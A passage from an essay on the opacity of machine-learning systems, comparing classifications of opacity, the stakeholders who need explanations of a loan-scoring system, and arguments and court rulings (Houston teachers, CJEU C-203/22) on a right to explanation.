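A partial remedy is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise so that nobody can work back from published results to an individual. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have evaded tax. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, answers truthfully on heads, and on tails says yes or no at random with equal chance. If 40 per cent say yes, about 25 percentage points come from the random answers. The other 15 come from the truthful half, so about 30 per cent of people have evaded tax.

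An evader says yes with probability ½ + ¼ = ¾ and anyone else with probability ¼. An evader is thus only three times as likely as anyone else to say yes, whatever methods of analysis people invent later. Because of this guarantee, Müller's "cannot possibly" applies only to data that nobody protected in time. The protection comes from changing the data in advance, which does not explain how any system works.

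### Four systems and what would help

Four examples make the remedies easier to compare. A lender uses a secret, hand-written scorecard that gives three points for sufficient income, one for having no debt and one for long residence. The lender approves applicants who score at least four. A developer has published the weights and code of a deep network but not its training data. A company sells access to a language model through an interface that accepts and returns text. A research team has trained its own network to identify fossil pollen in microscope images and has kept all the records.

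| What people don't know | Secret scorecard | Published deep network | Language model behind a paid interface | Pollen classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner conceals | disclosure | disclosure of the training data | disclosure | nothing concealed |
| How to read the material | teaching | teaching | teaching, after disclosure | teaching |
| How the system computes outputs | no further problem | analysis, in part | disclosure, then analysis in part | analysis, in part |
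| How training set the parameters | no training | disclosure, then analysis in part | disclosure, then analysis in part | analysis, in part |
| What the system has learned | no training | analysis, in part | tests from outside; more after disclosure | analysis where concepts exist, otherwise nothing known |
| What happened in one run | disclosure of the applicant's record | analysis of inputs and logs | disclosure of inputs and logs | analysis of slides and logs |
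| What the data may one day reveal about someone | no training data | nothing known, if the data are personal and unprotected | nothing known, if the data are personal and unprotected | no personal data |

Disclosure and a little teaching would solve every problem with the scorecard, although trade-secret law may protect a lender that refuses to disclose it. Even without disclosure, outsiders could work out the rule from the lender's answers if they could submit all eight possible applications. Real scoring systems have more inputs, but Mann and colleagues list reverse engineering as a remedy for concealment and cite SCHUFA, the German credit-scoring system, as an example.

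Disclosure helps much less with the language model. If the company published everything except the training data, the model would move one column to the left, and its users would have the problems of a published network. They would still benefit, because analysts could study the model's internal parts as well as its answers. Analysts could also learn details of a single run, such as whether the company had added instructions that the user couldn't see.

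The pollen team's problems are about analysis, since nobody is hiding anything from it. It may have to find out whether the network has learned the shape of the grains or some accident of the photographs. Creel reports a similar case in which Google researchers generated images of the features a network used to identify dumbbells. The images showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers thought the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. The usual fix is to retrain the network on better pictures, because it is hard to tell which units to change.

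If the pollen network has instead found a texture for which botanists have no word, a heatmap may show them where the texture is without helping them understand what it is. Even with a good description, they would need evidence about real pollen to know whether the texture distinguishes a species. Sullivan separates this "external" problem of validating a model against the world from the "internal" problem of seeing what inferences it makes. Analyzing the network cannot supply the external evidence. Boge thinks the missing link to scientific knowledge is a real obstacle to understanding, but that this diagnosis is incomplete because w-opacity is an obstacle too.

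The team may not need to remove all of this opacity. Duede (2022) argues that an opaque network can lead scientists to a justified breakthrough if they use it to discover something that they then justify in another way. Astronomers used a network to find four new pulsars and confirmed them by further observation. Similarly, a botanist can use a network to identify plants and check each surprising identification under the microscope.

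### Where the classifications conflict

Burrell, like Mann and colleagues, asks why someone lacks knowledge. Creel, Boge and Søgaard ask what the missing knowledge is about. Müller asks who lacks it and whether they could ever get it. All three questions can apply to a single case. For example, users of the paid language model lack knowledge of both its algorithm and its runs, partly because of concealment, and the company could partly relieve this opacity.

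These classifications together count against what Facchini and Termine call the "received view" in XAI research, which treats opacity as an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems, a by-product of their complexity and of how they represent information. Opacity due to secrecy or lack of skill doesn't fit this view, since a system can lose either kind without any change to its parameters.

Boge and Søgaard disagree about whether deep networks are opaque in a unique way. Boge finds no counterpart of w-opacity in simulations or other scientific models. Søgaard answers that nothing about deep networks' opacity is unique, because several other learning methods have the same mix of size, instrumental parameters and incremental training.

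In one of Boge's own examples, Baldi and colleagues (2014) compared deep networks with shallow networks and decision-tree methods on simulated particle collisions. The deep networks did nearly as well without the quantities that physicists normally calculate by hand as with them, while the other methods did much worse without them. The deep networks had evidently found equivalents of those quantities. This is good evidence that they are better at finding features that nobody specified, and so more likely to leave people wondering what they have found. It doesn't show that other methods never find such features.

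Søgaard places training-opacity under Creel's functional kind, as ignorance of an algorithm. But the two loan networks suggest that it is a lack of what Creel calls run transparency, which covers facts about a particular run of a program. Their weights differ only because the training examples came in a different order, and a person could know the learning algorithm perfectly without knowing that order.

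## Who needs to know what about a system

People need to know different things about the same system, so deciding what an explanation should contain requires finding out who is involved with the system and what each of them is trying to do.

### Six roles around one loan

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles. *Creators* build or own the system. *Operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs. *Executors* make decisions informed by those outputs, and *decision-subjects* are the people those decisions affect. *Data-subjects* are people whose personal data was used to train the system. *Examiners* audit or investigate it. Zednik uses one of the paper's scenarios, a loan application, to show how opacity keeps each of these people from doing something they need to do.

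| Role | In the loan case | What they cannot do while the system is opaque to them |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | the engineers who trained the network | find what to change when it makes bad decisions |
| Operator | the clerk who types in applications | enter the facts reliably |
| Executor | the manager who acts on the score | tell whether a score means high or low risk |
| Decision-subject | the refused applicant | challenge the refusal, or work out how to get a loan next time |
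| Data-subject | past borrowers whose repayment records the engineers used | find out what the lender holds about them and what deleting it would achieve |
| Examiner | a financial regulator or ombudsman | establish whether the lender discriminates |

Some of these failures are mundane. A clerk who doesn't know that a 1 for debt means *no* outstanding debt will enter 0 for a debt-free applicant. If that applicant has sufficient income and short residence, the lender will wrongly refuse the loan. The manager can also misread a score of 4, which means "approve" from one of the two small loan networks and "refuse" from the other.

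Tomsett and colleagues point out that past borrowers may want to know how deleting their data would affect a lender's system before they ask for the deletion. A neural network trained on the data works exactly as before until someone retrains it, whereas a method that compares each new applicant with the most similar stored cases changes at once.

Examiners usually review past decisions, so the lender must either store the explanation it gave at the time or be able to produce the same one again. If it retrains its network, it must also keep the old versions.

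### Marr's levels and Zednik's four questions

To give a general account of what people in each role need to know, Zednik adapted a framework from the vision scientist David Marr. In 1982 Marr described three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information, using a supermarket cash register as one of his examples.

An explanation at the *computational level* covers what the register computes, which is the sum of the prices, and why a sum is the right thing for a shop to compute. For instance, the bill shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier rings up the goods, and addition gives the same total in any order. An explanation at the *algorithmic level* covers how the register gets the sum, which might be by adding the digits column by column and carrying. An explanation at the *implementational level* covers which physical parts perform the addition, such as toothed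 wheels or transistors.

The levels are partly independent. The two small loan networks are the same at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level because their weights differ. Either could run on a laptop or a phone.

Zednik splits the computational level in two and so arrives at four questions:

- A *what-question* asks which output follows which input. For the lender's rule, a list of the eight possible applicants with their decisions is a complete answer.
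- A *why-question* asks which regularity in the world the model tracks. The answer says what the inputs and outputs stand for, and whether those things are connected in the way the model connects them.
- A *how-question* asks which internal variables turn the input into the output.
- A *where-question* asks which physical components carry those variables.

His example of a well-answered how-question is a study by Hupkes and colleagues (2018) of networks that work out sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), reading from left to right. A network that works out the inner bracket first should represent −1 after reading the 3. One that keeps a running total, flipping signs as needed, should represent 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at that point. The researchers used secondary networks to read numbers off the first networks' internal values, and the results fitted the running total better.

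Where-questions matter to engineers who choose or repair specialised chips. They can also matter to others, such as an applicant who cares which country's law applies to the computer that processes her data.

According to Zednik, operators mostly ask what-questions, and creators mostly ask how- and where-questions. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects mostly ask why-questions.

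The last grouping covers rather different needs. When the refused applicant learns that her debt and short residence led to the refusal, she gets an answer to a what-question, with the lender's codes translated into facts about her life. That may satisfy her. If she then asks whether people with short residence really do repay less often, she is asking about a regularity in the world, and the first answer doesn't help her with that.

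### When residence may stand in for foreign birth

An examiner who suspects discrimination needs an answer to that further question. Suppose the lender doesn't record where applicants were born, but the examiner suspects that long residence stands in for birth in the country. Zednik says that why-questions call for "looking out" at the environment in which the system learned and operates, instead of "looking inside" it. Here, the network contains a weight for residence and nothing about birthplace, so examining the weight won't show whom it affects.

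The examiner needs facts about the applicants. Among those who have sufficient income and a debt, length of residence decides the outcome. If 1,000 such applicants include 800 born in the country, of whom 80 per cent have long residence, the lender refuses the other 160, or 20 per cent. If only 30 per cent of the 200 born abroad have long residence, it refuses 140 of them, or 70 per cent.

These figures show a disparity, but not what the model is tracking. To find that out, the examiner has to compare people born in the country with each other, and people born abroad with each other. If long residence makes no difference to repayment within either group, it can predict repayment only by separating the two groups. If it makes a difference within each group, the model is also tracking something else about repayment, although the disparity remains.

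The data for this comparison may be missing. *Performance, Opaqueness, Consequences, and Assumptions* (Biecek, 2022) notes that a lender who gives credit only to people it expects to repay collects no new data about the rest. Here the lender never learns whether applicants with a debt and short residence would have repaid. It lends to debt-free applicants with sufficient income regardless of their length of residence, so the examiner can make the comparison among them and hope that the result also holds for applicants with a debt.

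Zednik's advice works less well for a larger model. With thirty inputs, a network might combine postcode, occupation and residence into an internal pattern that correlates closely with foreign birth. The examiner would then have good reason to look inside the network as well, perhaps with a secondary network like the ones in the arithmetic study. Finding such a pattern wouldn't prove that the model uses it, but the examiner would know what to test.

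Zednik's own examples also involve some analysis of the model. He retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds, but someone would still have had to recognise them as clouds and know that the weather differed between the two sets of photographs. So "looking out" is necessary for answering a why-question but often not sufficient.

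### Different people in the same role

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) argues that roles are too coarse to show what people need. A doctor and a patient can both count as executors, because the doctor decides what to prescribe and the patient decides whether to go ahead. Yet they need very different explanations. Tomsett and colleagues themselves debated which of the two was the executor.

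Suresh and colleagues describe what people know separately from what they need. Knowledge may be formal (theories), instrumental (how to use tools) or personal (lived experience), and each kind may concern machine learning, the subject matter of the data or the wider social setting. Needs have three levels, from long-term goals (such as understanding a model) to objectives (such as contesting a decision) to tasks (such as checking whether one prediction is reliable). After coding 58 papers on interpretability with this scheme, they concluded that it captured distinctions that labels like "expert" and "non-expert" miss.

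Their loan example shows why personal knowledge matters. In the United States, *redlining* was the practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods, largely on racial grounds. An explanation that covers only the model and its training data omits this history. An applicant who grew up in such a neighbourhood may realise before the engineer does that a postcode can stand in for race, even if she knows nothing about neural networks. Lawyers and activists, as well as decision-subjects, may want to contest a decision.

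Zednik admits that people in the same role differ in background, training and preferences, but he sets those differences aside, which is reasonable for a first guess about what to explain. The finer scheme can describe almost anyone, but it separates needs from roles and knowledge, so a developer still has to find out what a particular person needs.

People can also hold several roles at once, as Tomsett and colleagues allow. Someone who plans a route with a phone app is its operator, executor and decision-subject. A loan applicant who borrowed from the same lender five years ago may be both a decision-subject and a data-subject, and may want to know whether her old records now count against her. A person's needs can also change while their role stays the same. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) divides the people involved in industry projects into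 builders, breakers and consumers of models, and finds that their tasks vary with the stage of the project.

### When one person's explanation harms another

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that it would have approved her without the debt. She could pay the debt off, which would probably make her a safer borrower, or move it into her brother's name, which would change only the record. If she posts the lender's explanation online and enough people hide their debts, an empty debt record will stop predicting repayment, and the lender may tighten its rule for everyone.

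Tomsett and colleagues mention this worry about gaming as one of several clashes between roles. The worry is more serious when people can easily fake an input. A lender that checks debts against a credit register has less reason to keep its rule secret than one that relies on applicants' own statements. Secrecy also has a drawback for the lender, because it keeps honest applicants from learning how to become better borrowers.

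The interests of applicants and past borrowers also clash. The lender could explain a refusal by describing a similar customer who defaulted, but that might reveal that customer's private affairs. Tomsett and colleagues suggest giving different roles access to different kinds of explanation. They expect the system's owners to decide who gets what, which is realistic but leaves the choice to a party that may have something to hide.

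### Reasons outside the model

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, objects that Zednik's approach of matching methods to roles leaves out the social and ethical values people use to judge explanations. Kasirzadeh also adds "normativity thinkers", meaning ethicists, social scientists and other critics, to the six roles.

The main example is Nora, a competent candidate whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Three kinds of explanation refer to features of her application. One cites a correlation, another a causal or counterfactual dependence, and the third a comparison with a similar candidate, such as Aron, who has much the same CV but stayed longer in his jobs. Three more kinds refer to the system's design. They cite the data its designers trained it on, the features they chose to represent people by, or its mathematics, including what it optimises.

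Whether an applicant gets a loan can depend on the system's design. Suppose a lender estimates each applicant's chance of default and assumes that a default costs it ten times what it earns from a repaid loan. Lending is then profitable on average only if the chance of default is below one in eleven, or about 9 per cent. If a default costs only five times as much, the limit is one in six, or about 17 per cent. The same applicant, with a 12 per cent chance of default, would be refused in the first case and get a loan in the second. An explanation that listed only her own features would leave out part of the reason for the refusal.

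Kasirzadeh's scheme also covers an applicant who understands the rule but wonders why the lender considers residence at all. She is asking about the lender's choice of how to represent people. Such choices can do harm. Kasirzadeh cites a study of systems that allocated healthcare using predicted costs as the measure of its benefit, with bad results for Black patients.

The treatment of values is less convincing. Suppose the algorithm rejected Nora because she is a woman. Kasirzadeh says that this explanation may be true and understandable but isn't a good one, since gender should have played no part. That seems to count a fault in the decision as a fault in the explanation. Nora would want exactly this explanation if she meant to complain. An explanation doesn't get worse because it reveals something shameful, though values do help determine which explanations are worth looking for and whether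 a decision is acceptable once people have its explanation.

### People without a role

Someone who never borrows from the lender or applies to it has none of the six roles. But as a citizen, she may live in a society where such systems allocate credit, and may have to vote on how the law should treat them.

Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) concerns publics of this kind, including people whose view of the world depends on how search engines and social media rank content. Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among those subject to some power, that its holder exercises it rightfully. People who cannot follow the reasons for a system's decisions have no good basis for that belief, even if the decisions are accurate, so Abiri treats opacity as a defect in legitimacy.

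Instead of an explanation of every output, Abiri would accept published principles that state what a system is meant to do and what it will not do, short letters of reasons for decisions with serious consequences, and a reliable way to have a decision reviewed. Citizens could use the principles even if they had no decision to complain about. But if legitimacy is a matter of what people believe, reassuring principles could increase it even if they misdescribed the model. Citizens who want to know whether a system *deserves* their acceptance also need someone independent to check the principles for accuracy.

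Groups can also be disadvantaged in ways that no member can see. In the residence example, the lender could accurately tell each of the 140 foreign-born applicants it refused that the reasons were a debt and short residence. The 160 native-born applicants it refused would get the same explanation. The disparity appears only when someone counts the refusals by birthplace. An examiner could do that, but many systems have no examiner until somebody complains, and here nobody has an obvious reason to complain. Biecek wants developers to ask, before building a model, which groups it might harm and how they would notice.

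### What affected people ask for

Most lists of needs come from researchers or practitioners. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) instead let 24 people with little or no experience of AI ask their own questions. Twelve, mainly job-seekers and employment counsellors, considered an algorithm for predicting job-seekers' chances of finding work, which Austria's employment agency had developed but never put into use. The other twelve, mainly retirees and care workers, considered a wristband that detects falls. Each participant had half an hour for questions and then voted on whether to adopt the system. The vote on the employment algorithm was five for and six against, with one vote missing, and the vote on the wristband was eleven for and one against.

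The researchers compared the questions with an existing list that came from AI developers and designers. That list already included most of the technical questions, such as what data the system learned from and what mistakes it was likely to make, but none of the questions about the system's context and use. Participants wanted to know why anyone planned to deploy it, who was responsible, how people could misuse it and what would happen afterwards. Those who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked.

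Zednik's four questions don't cover such concerns well, because his why-questions are about the regularity that a model tracks, not the motives of the organisation that uses it. However, the study was small and asked people to vote as if in a referendum, so they were thinking partly as citizens. Someone who has received a refusal letter may have narrower questions.

Job applicants in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of interviews conducted by AI, didn't know whether the system assessed their facial expressions, who would see the recordings or how long the company would keep them. One suspected that the interview was only a way to collect training data, which would have made the applicant a data-subject rather than a decision-subject. Explanations under the EU's AI Act also cover more than the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that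 the Act provides for explanations of a high-risk system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

People also disagree about the form an explanation should take. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), some participants liked complete explanations because they gave the big picture, while others liked short contrastive ones because they showed the key thing to improve. Their reasons varied with the kind of decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under EU data-protection law, adds the more practical criterion of whether an explanation helps people exercise their rights.

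None of this shows how much people want explanations compared with other things. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) measured this with 1,919 job-seekers in the United States. Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems with randomly varied features. The researchers then calculated how much each feature raised the chance that someone chose a system.

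| Feature | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A human decides after the AI's suggestion, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30 to 10 per cent of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| A "meaningful explanation" | 12.8 |
| An independent bias audit | 6.8 |

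Respondents valued an explanation about as much when the system made few mistakes as when it made many. If they had wanted explanations only to catch errors, they should have valued them more as the error rate rose. They may have wanted to be treated with respect, or they may have doubted that an explanation would help them correct anything. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. The choices were also hypothetical, the features cost nothing, and respondents had to imagine for themselves what a "meaningful explanation" would contain.

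The low value of the audit may be misleading, because asking people one at a time what they want for themselves is likely to understate what a group needs to know. An audit can reveal disparities that no individual explanation shows, but its benefits are spread over a whole group, and a rejected applicant can't use it to reopen her own case.

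## What opacity does to people subject to a decision

Wang and colleagues found that job-seekers wanted explanations even from a hiring system that rarely made mistakes. Whether anyone owes them an explanation is a separate question. Philosophers who think so usually reason along these lines:

1. People must be able to plan around decisions that weigh heavily on their lives, and to contest them.
2. They can do this only if they know the grounds of those decisions.
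3. An opaque system withholds the grounds.
4. So an institution that uses an opaque system for such decisions wrongs the people subject to them.

The grounds are the facts that counted and the rule for how they counted. For the refused loan applicant, they are her debt, her short residence and the lender's rule that an applicant with enough income needs to do better on only one of the two. The "must" in the first premise is moral. People can live without knowing what a lender wants from them, but on this view a lender with power over them shouldn't put them in that position.

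### Autonomy and self-advocacy

*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) bases the argument on how people plan their lives. People study for degrees and drive carefully partly because they expect this to affect what employers and insurers decide about them. If they don't know which factors affect an algorithm's decisions, they lose some autonomy, by which Vaassen means the ability to shape their lives by their own plans. He calls a system opaque to someone to the extent that she isn't in a position to grasp what causes its outcomes. A cause, roughly, is a factor that would change the outcome if it changed and the other factors stayed the same. The third premise is therefore true by definition, because opacity in this sense includes not knowing how to influence the outcomes.

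Vredenburgh, in *The right to explanation*, covers contesting decisions as well as planning around them. She begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and eventually execute without telling him the charge. He doesn't know the rules, so he can't follow them to avoid punishment, and he can't appeal. He lacks "informed self-advocacy", a cluster of abilities to put one's interests to the people who make the rules, to adjust one's behaviour to the rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness.

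Vredenburgh sets three tests for whether this interest grounds a right. The interest must be weighty, widespread and under threat; no other protection can serve it as well; and the right must impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people can't avoid, or can avoid only by giving up something as important as credit or work. The right therefore doesn't cover a streaming service's film recommendations, but it may cover a welfare office's refusals, even if the office doesn't use computers.

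The two versions lead to different conclusions when a person has nothing left to plan. Vaassen's argument gives little reason to explain the decision to a man who was refused a mortgage at 64 and will never apply for another, but he may still want to know whether the bank made a mistake.

### Causes and justifying reasons

The refused applicant may know the lender's rule and still ask why residence should count. Müller holds that people who ask "why?" about such a decision want reasons that justify it, not only its causes. An accurate account of the causes may not justify the decision, as when the cause is the applicant's sex.

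Vredenburgh calls the two kinds of answer causal and normative explanations. She adds a third, the intentional explanation, which gives the reasons the decision-maker acted on. For example, the lender may have copied the residence question from a competitor's form, even though the best argument for asking it is that settled borrowers repay more often. On her account, a normative explanation gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. It doesn't have to convince people, but it gives them reasons they can dispute. American agencies publish their reasons when they invite comments on a proposed rule, because a citizen asked only whether internet providers should treat all traffic equally may not know what to consider.

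Training makes normative explanations harder to give. If the lender's network has learned to count residence, nobody at the lender decided to count it. The lender can point out that the network predicts repayment well, which is a reason to use it but doesn't settle whether residence should have counted against this applicant. Taylor (2023) argues more generally, in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, that many of the motives for demanding explanations call for information about reasons, which may be impossible to extract from an automated system.

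Müller wants the people who use the system to be able to explain the decisions they base on it, and doesn't expect the system to supply the reasons. This seems right, but they can't defend what a network responds to until they know what that is. A lender that never looks has no reason to offer, however good the predictions are. If it discovers the residence pattern, it can test that pattern and then defend or remove it.

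### Would a fair and accurate refusal wrong anyone?

Vaassen tests this with an imaginary program, GOV-1, which screens all applications for government jobs. It picks better candidates than any human team or rival program. It is also fair, the government answers for the program's mistakes, and applicants can ask for a fresh decision from a non-AI process. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers to its questionnaire. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether she needs better grades or a year abroad, or how much time with her friends is worth giving up for either.

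The example shows that a system can be accurate, fair and open to appeal and still lack something valuable. It is less clear that this lack wrongs the student. She doesn't know which skills employers will want in twenty years either, and nobody wrongs her by not telling her. The difference must be that the government controls these jobs and chose this way of filling them. She can complain about officials' silence if they know how GOV-1 weighs the answers, or about their decision to use it if they don't.

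The student also needs the information before she applies, so even a good rejection letter would come too late. Taylor argues that an explanation can support autonomy even when the person can't change the outcome. Someone who knows that an insurer turned her down because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different healthcare system. If officials chose at random, a rejected applicant who knows this can stop trying to improve her application.

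Real systems also make mistakes, and people can't tell from an accuracy rate whether the decision about them was wrong. If a lender wrongly refuses five applicants in every hundred, those five get the same letter as the people it rightly refused. They could all ask for a review, as GOV-1's applicants can. But without the reasons for the refusal, they can't tell whether it is worth asking or what evidence to bring.

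Abiri cites research that found people accept adverse decisions more readily when the authorities give them an explanation they can understand. That is a good reason for an institution to explain its decisions, but it doesn't establish that withholding an explanation wrongs anyone.

Vaassen also discusses three drawbacks of openness. If an expensive private university improves people's chances, publishing that fact mostly helps those who can pay. Applicants who know what GOV-1 rewards may game it, just as borrowers may hide their debts. And experts who have to justify themselves to the public may stop relying on good reasons that only experts can follow, a worry he takes from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. Vaassen claims only that transparency is valuable as a means to autonomy, and he accepts that other goods can outweigh it. The argument's conclusion should therefore be that withholding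 the grounds for a weighty decision wrongs people unless there is a good enough reason to withhold them.

### How much a person needs to know

Knowing the rule is usually enough for planning. According to Vaassen, an applicant needs to know robust patterns that connect what she can change with what the system decides. He imagines that a Twitter handle without numerals helps white women with foreign law degrees by 0.02 per cent and does nothing for anyone else. Nobody needs to know that pattern, but a student should know if people without a degree almost never succeed.

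Analysts can look for such patterns by recording how a network's outputs vary with its inputs, without understanding its internal workings. This weakens the third premise. Even if a network is opaque to its own engineers, an applicant can still learn the grounds for its decision if somebody has tested it well enough to tell her how its decisions depend on her circumstances. According to Vaassen, whether outside testing can reliably show this is an open empirical question, to be settled case by case.

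A lender's whole decision rule can be more useful to an applicant than a list of single changes that would each reverse a refusal. Suppose an applicant has a low income, a debt and a short time at her address, and the lender would still refuse her if she changed any one of these. The list would be empty, but the rule would show her that she needs a higher income and either no debt or a longer time at her address.

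Vredenburgh thinks that planning also requires facts about the world, such as what generally helps people repay their loans, so that borrowers don't just improve their records. But these facts aren't enough on their own, because a lender may compare debt with income or with the size of the loan, and an applicant who doesn't know which could work hard to improve the wrong ratio.

Knowing the rule can also be enough to catch mistakes. Vredenburgh gives the example of an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid welfare benefits. The algorithm spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year, although many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Suppose a fruit picker earns $26,000 in half a year, then earns nothing and claims benefits in the other half. The algorithm assigns her $1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she seems to have been earning while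 she claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their debt notices without an explanation of their own case.

Other faults are harder to recognise. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer rejected him. The applications included a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Vredenburgh argues that most people in Behm's position would not have known what to make of the score without knowing why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

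That may be so, but Behm got as far as he did without any explanation from the employers. He had one piece of evidence and a lawyer in the family, and most rejected applicants don't have the lawyer. Vredenburgh partly accepts this, because the right to explanation she defends includes free experts and advocates. She cites an Indiana programme that automated welfare decisions. Claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which signature was missing.

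### The double-standard dispute

People who make decisions aren't very transparent either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and three colleagues, argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer may decide largely on first impressions, misjudge his own motives and give respectable reasons afterwards. Courts and officials accept explanations that name a few factors and briefly defend the decisive one, and nobody asks them to describe what happened in their brains.

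Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they want it to require the kind of reasons people give one another, not an account of the system's internal workings. They fear that regulators will otherwise insist on simple systems and reject more accurate ones to get a level of transparency that human decision-makers don't offer.

Many people do seem to apply a double standard to human and machine decisions. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, think unexplained decisions by judges, recruiters and doctors bother people less than those by machines because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, the double standard rests partly on an illusion, and we could correct it just as well by expecting more explanation from judges as by expecting less from machines.

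Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend the double standard and, as Taylor notes, want automated systems to meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. One of their points is that if a machine goes wrong because of a technical detail, nobody will understand its behaviour without an explanation of its design. Suppose the lender's software stores a blank debt field as 0, its code for an outstanding debt. An everyday explanation would be that the lender refused the applicant because of her debt, but she has none. To find the error, somebody has to learn how the software handles blanks.

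Günther and Kasirzadeh are right about such faults, but their point applies only narrowly. The applicant only has to hear that her record shows a debt, and the engineer who repairs the software can deal with the rest. It is also doubtful that this is a double standard. If a clerk kept misreading forms because his eyesight was failing, his employer would need to know about his eyes, not his reasons. With clerks and machines alike, the explanation has to be at the level where the fault lies. One real difference is that people have a right to privacy, so examiners may look much further into a machine than into a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention this difference but don't develop it.

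The number of people affected is probably a better reason to ask more of machines. A loan officer who is prejudiced against newcomers harms his own customers, but they can try another bank. If every bank buys the same model and it is biased against newcomers, they have no other bank to try. Conversely, Vredenburgh argues that detailed explanations of any one scoring model matter less where banks have to use several. Giving reasons can also make a person more consistent. A loan officer who has told one customer that short residence counted against her is under some pressure to treat the next customer the same way. When a separate program writes explanations for a model, those explanations don't constrain the model's later decisions.

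The original argument doesn't depend on this dispute, because an applicant needs to know why she was refused in order to plan or complain, whether a network or a committee made the decision. Vaassen and Vredenburgh both apply their arguments to human decisions too.

### The Houston teachers

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers could lose their jobs over low scores. The software's owner, a private company called SAS, treated its workings as trade secrets, so teachers had no way to check their scores. The teachers' union and several teachers sued, and a federal court ruled on the main legal questions in May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*.

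The court rejected the claim that it was irrational to judge teachers by these scores. The constitutional test for rationality is easy to meet, and governments may use imprecise methods. But the court allowed a different claim to go to trial. A public employer may not take away a protected job without a fair procedure, and the judge found that teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Mistakes could come from bad data or faulty code. Even a known mistake was hard to correct, because the district would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

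The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that if secret algorithms made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the trade secrets intact. The case was settled before trial in October 2017. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the teachers couldn't verify them, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

This case counts against the view that knowing how outputs depend on inputs is enough. The teachers knew roughly what the model rewarded, but to challenge a score they also needed the data and the method, so that someone could recalculate it. The loan example doesn't show this difference between knowing what a model rewards and being able to check its result, because its rule is so simple that anyone who knows it can recalculate the decision.

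### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In Austria a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing ten euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had assessed her automatically and found she wasn't creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that conclusion. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. An Austrian court held that the agency hadn't given her enough information, but the Vienna city authorities, who were responsible for enforcing that judgment, declined to act. A second Austrian court then asked the EU Court of Justice what "meaningful information about the logic involved" requires.

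The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. The agency has to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. It can't just send her an algorithm or a description of every step, because she wouldn't understand either. It may be enough to explain how far different data about her would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court held that people need this information to express their view and contest the decision, and this reasoning resembles the second premise.

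By this standard, the lender would have to tell the refused applicant what counted against her, and could do so by saying which changes would have got her the loan. It couldn't give her a plausible story that doesn't match the model, because it must explain the principles "actually applied". The Court requires something like a causal explanation, so the lender wouldn't have to defend its use of residence. But an applicant who knows the principles is in a better position to object to them.

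A company that invokes trade secrets must still give the information it considers protected to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out national laws, such as an Austrian provision, that deny access as a general rule whenever trade secrets are at stake.

Vaassen argued in 2022 that companies could block explanations by citing trade secrets, even though a useful explanation need not reveal any code. He thought people would have little use for their right if they had to prove this for every request. The ruling helps them because the company must now put its material before an authority. But the interests are still weighed case by case, and sometimes the decision rule is itself the secret. In the loan example, two accurate letters would reveal the rule, one to the original applicant and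 one to someone who lacks only sufficient income. Anyone who compares them, and assumes that a favourable fact never hurts an application, can work out the lender's decision for all eight possible applicants.

The Houston judge took a different approach, under which the company could keep its secrets but a public employer could not base dismissals on scores that nobody could check. This protects employees without weighing competing interests. But it rests on a constitutional duty that binds public bodies, so it wouldn't help someone turned down by a private bank.

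### The law in October 2026

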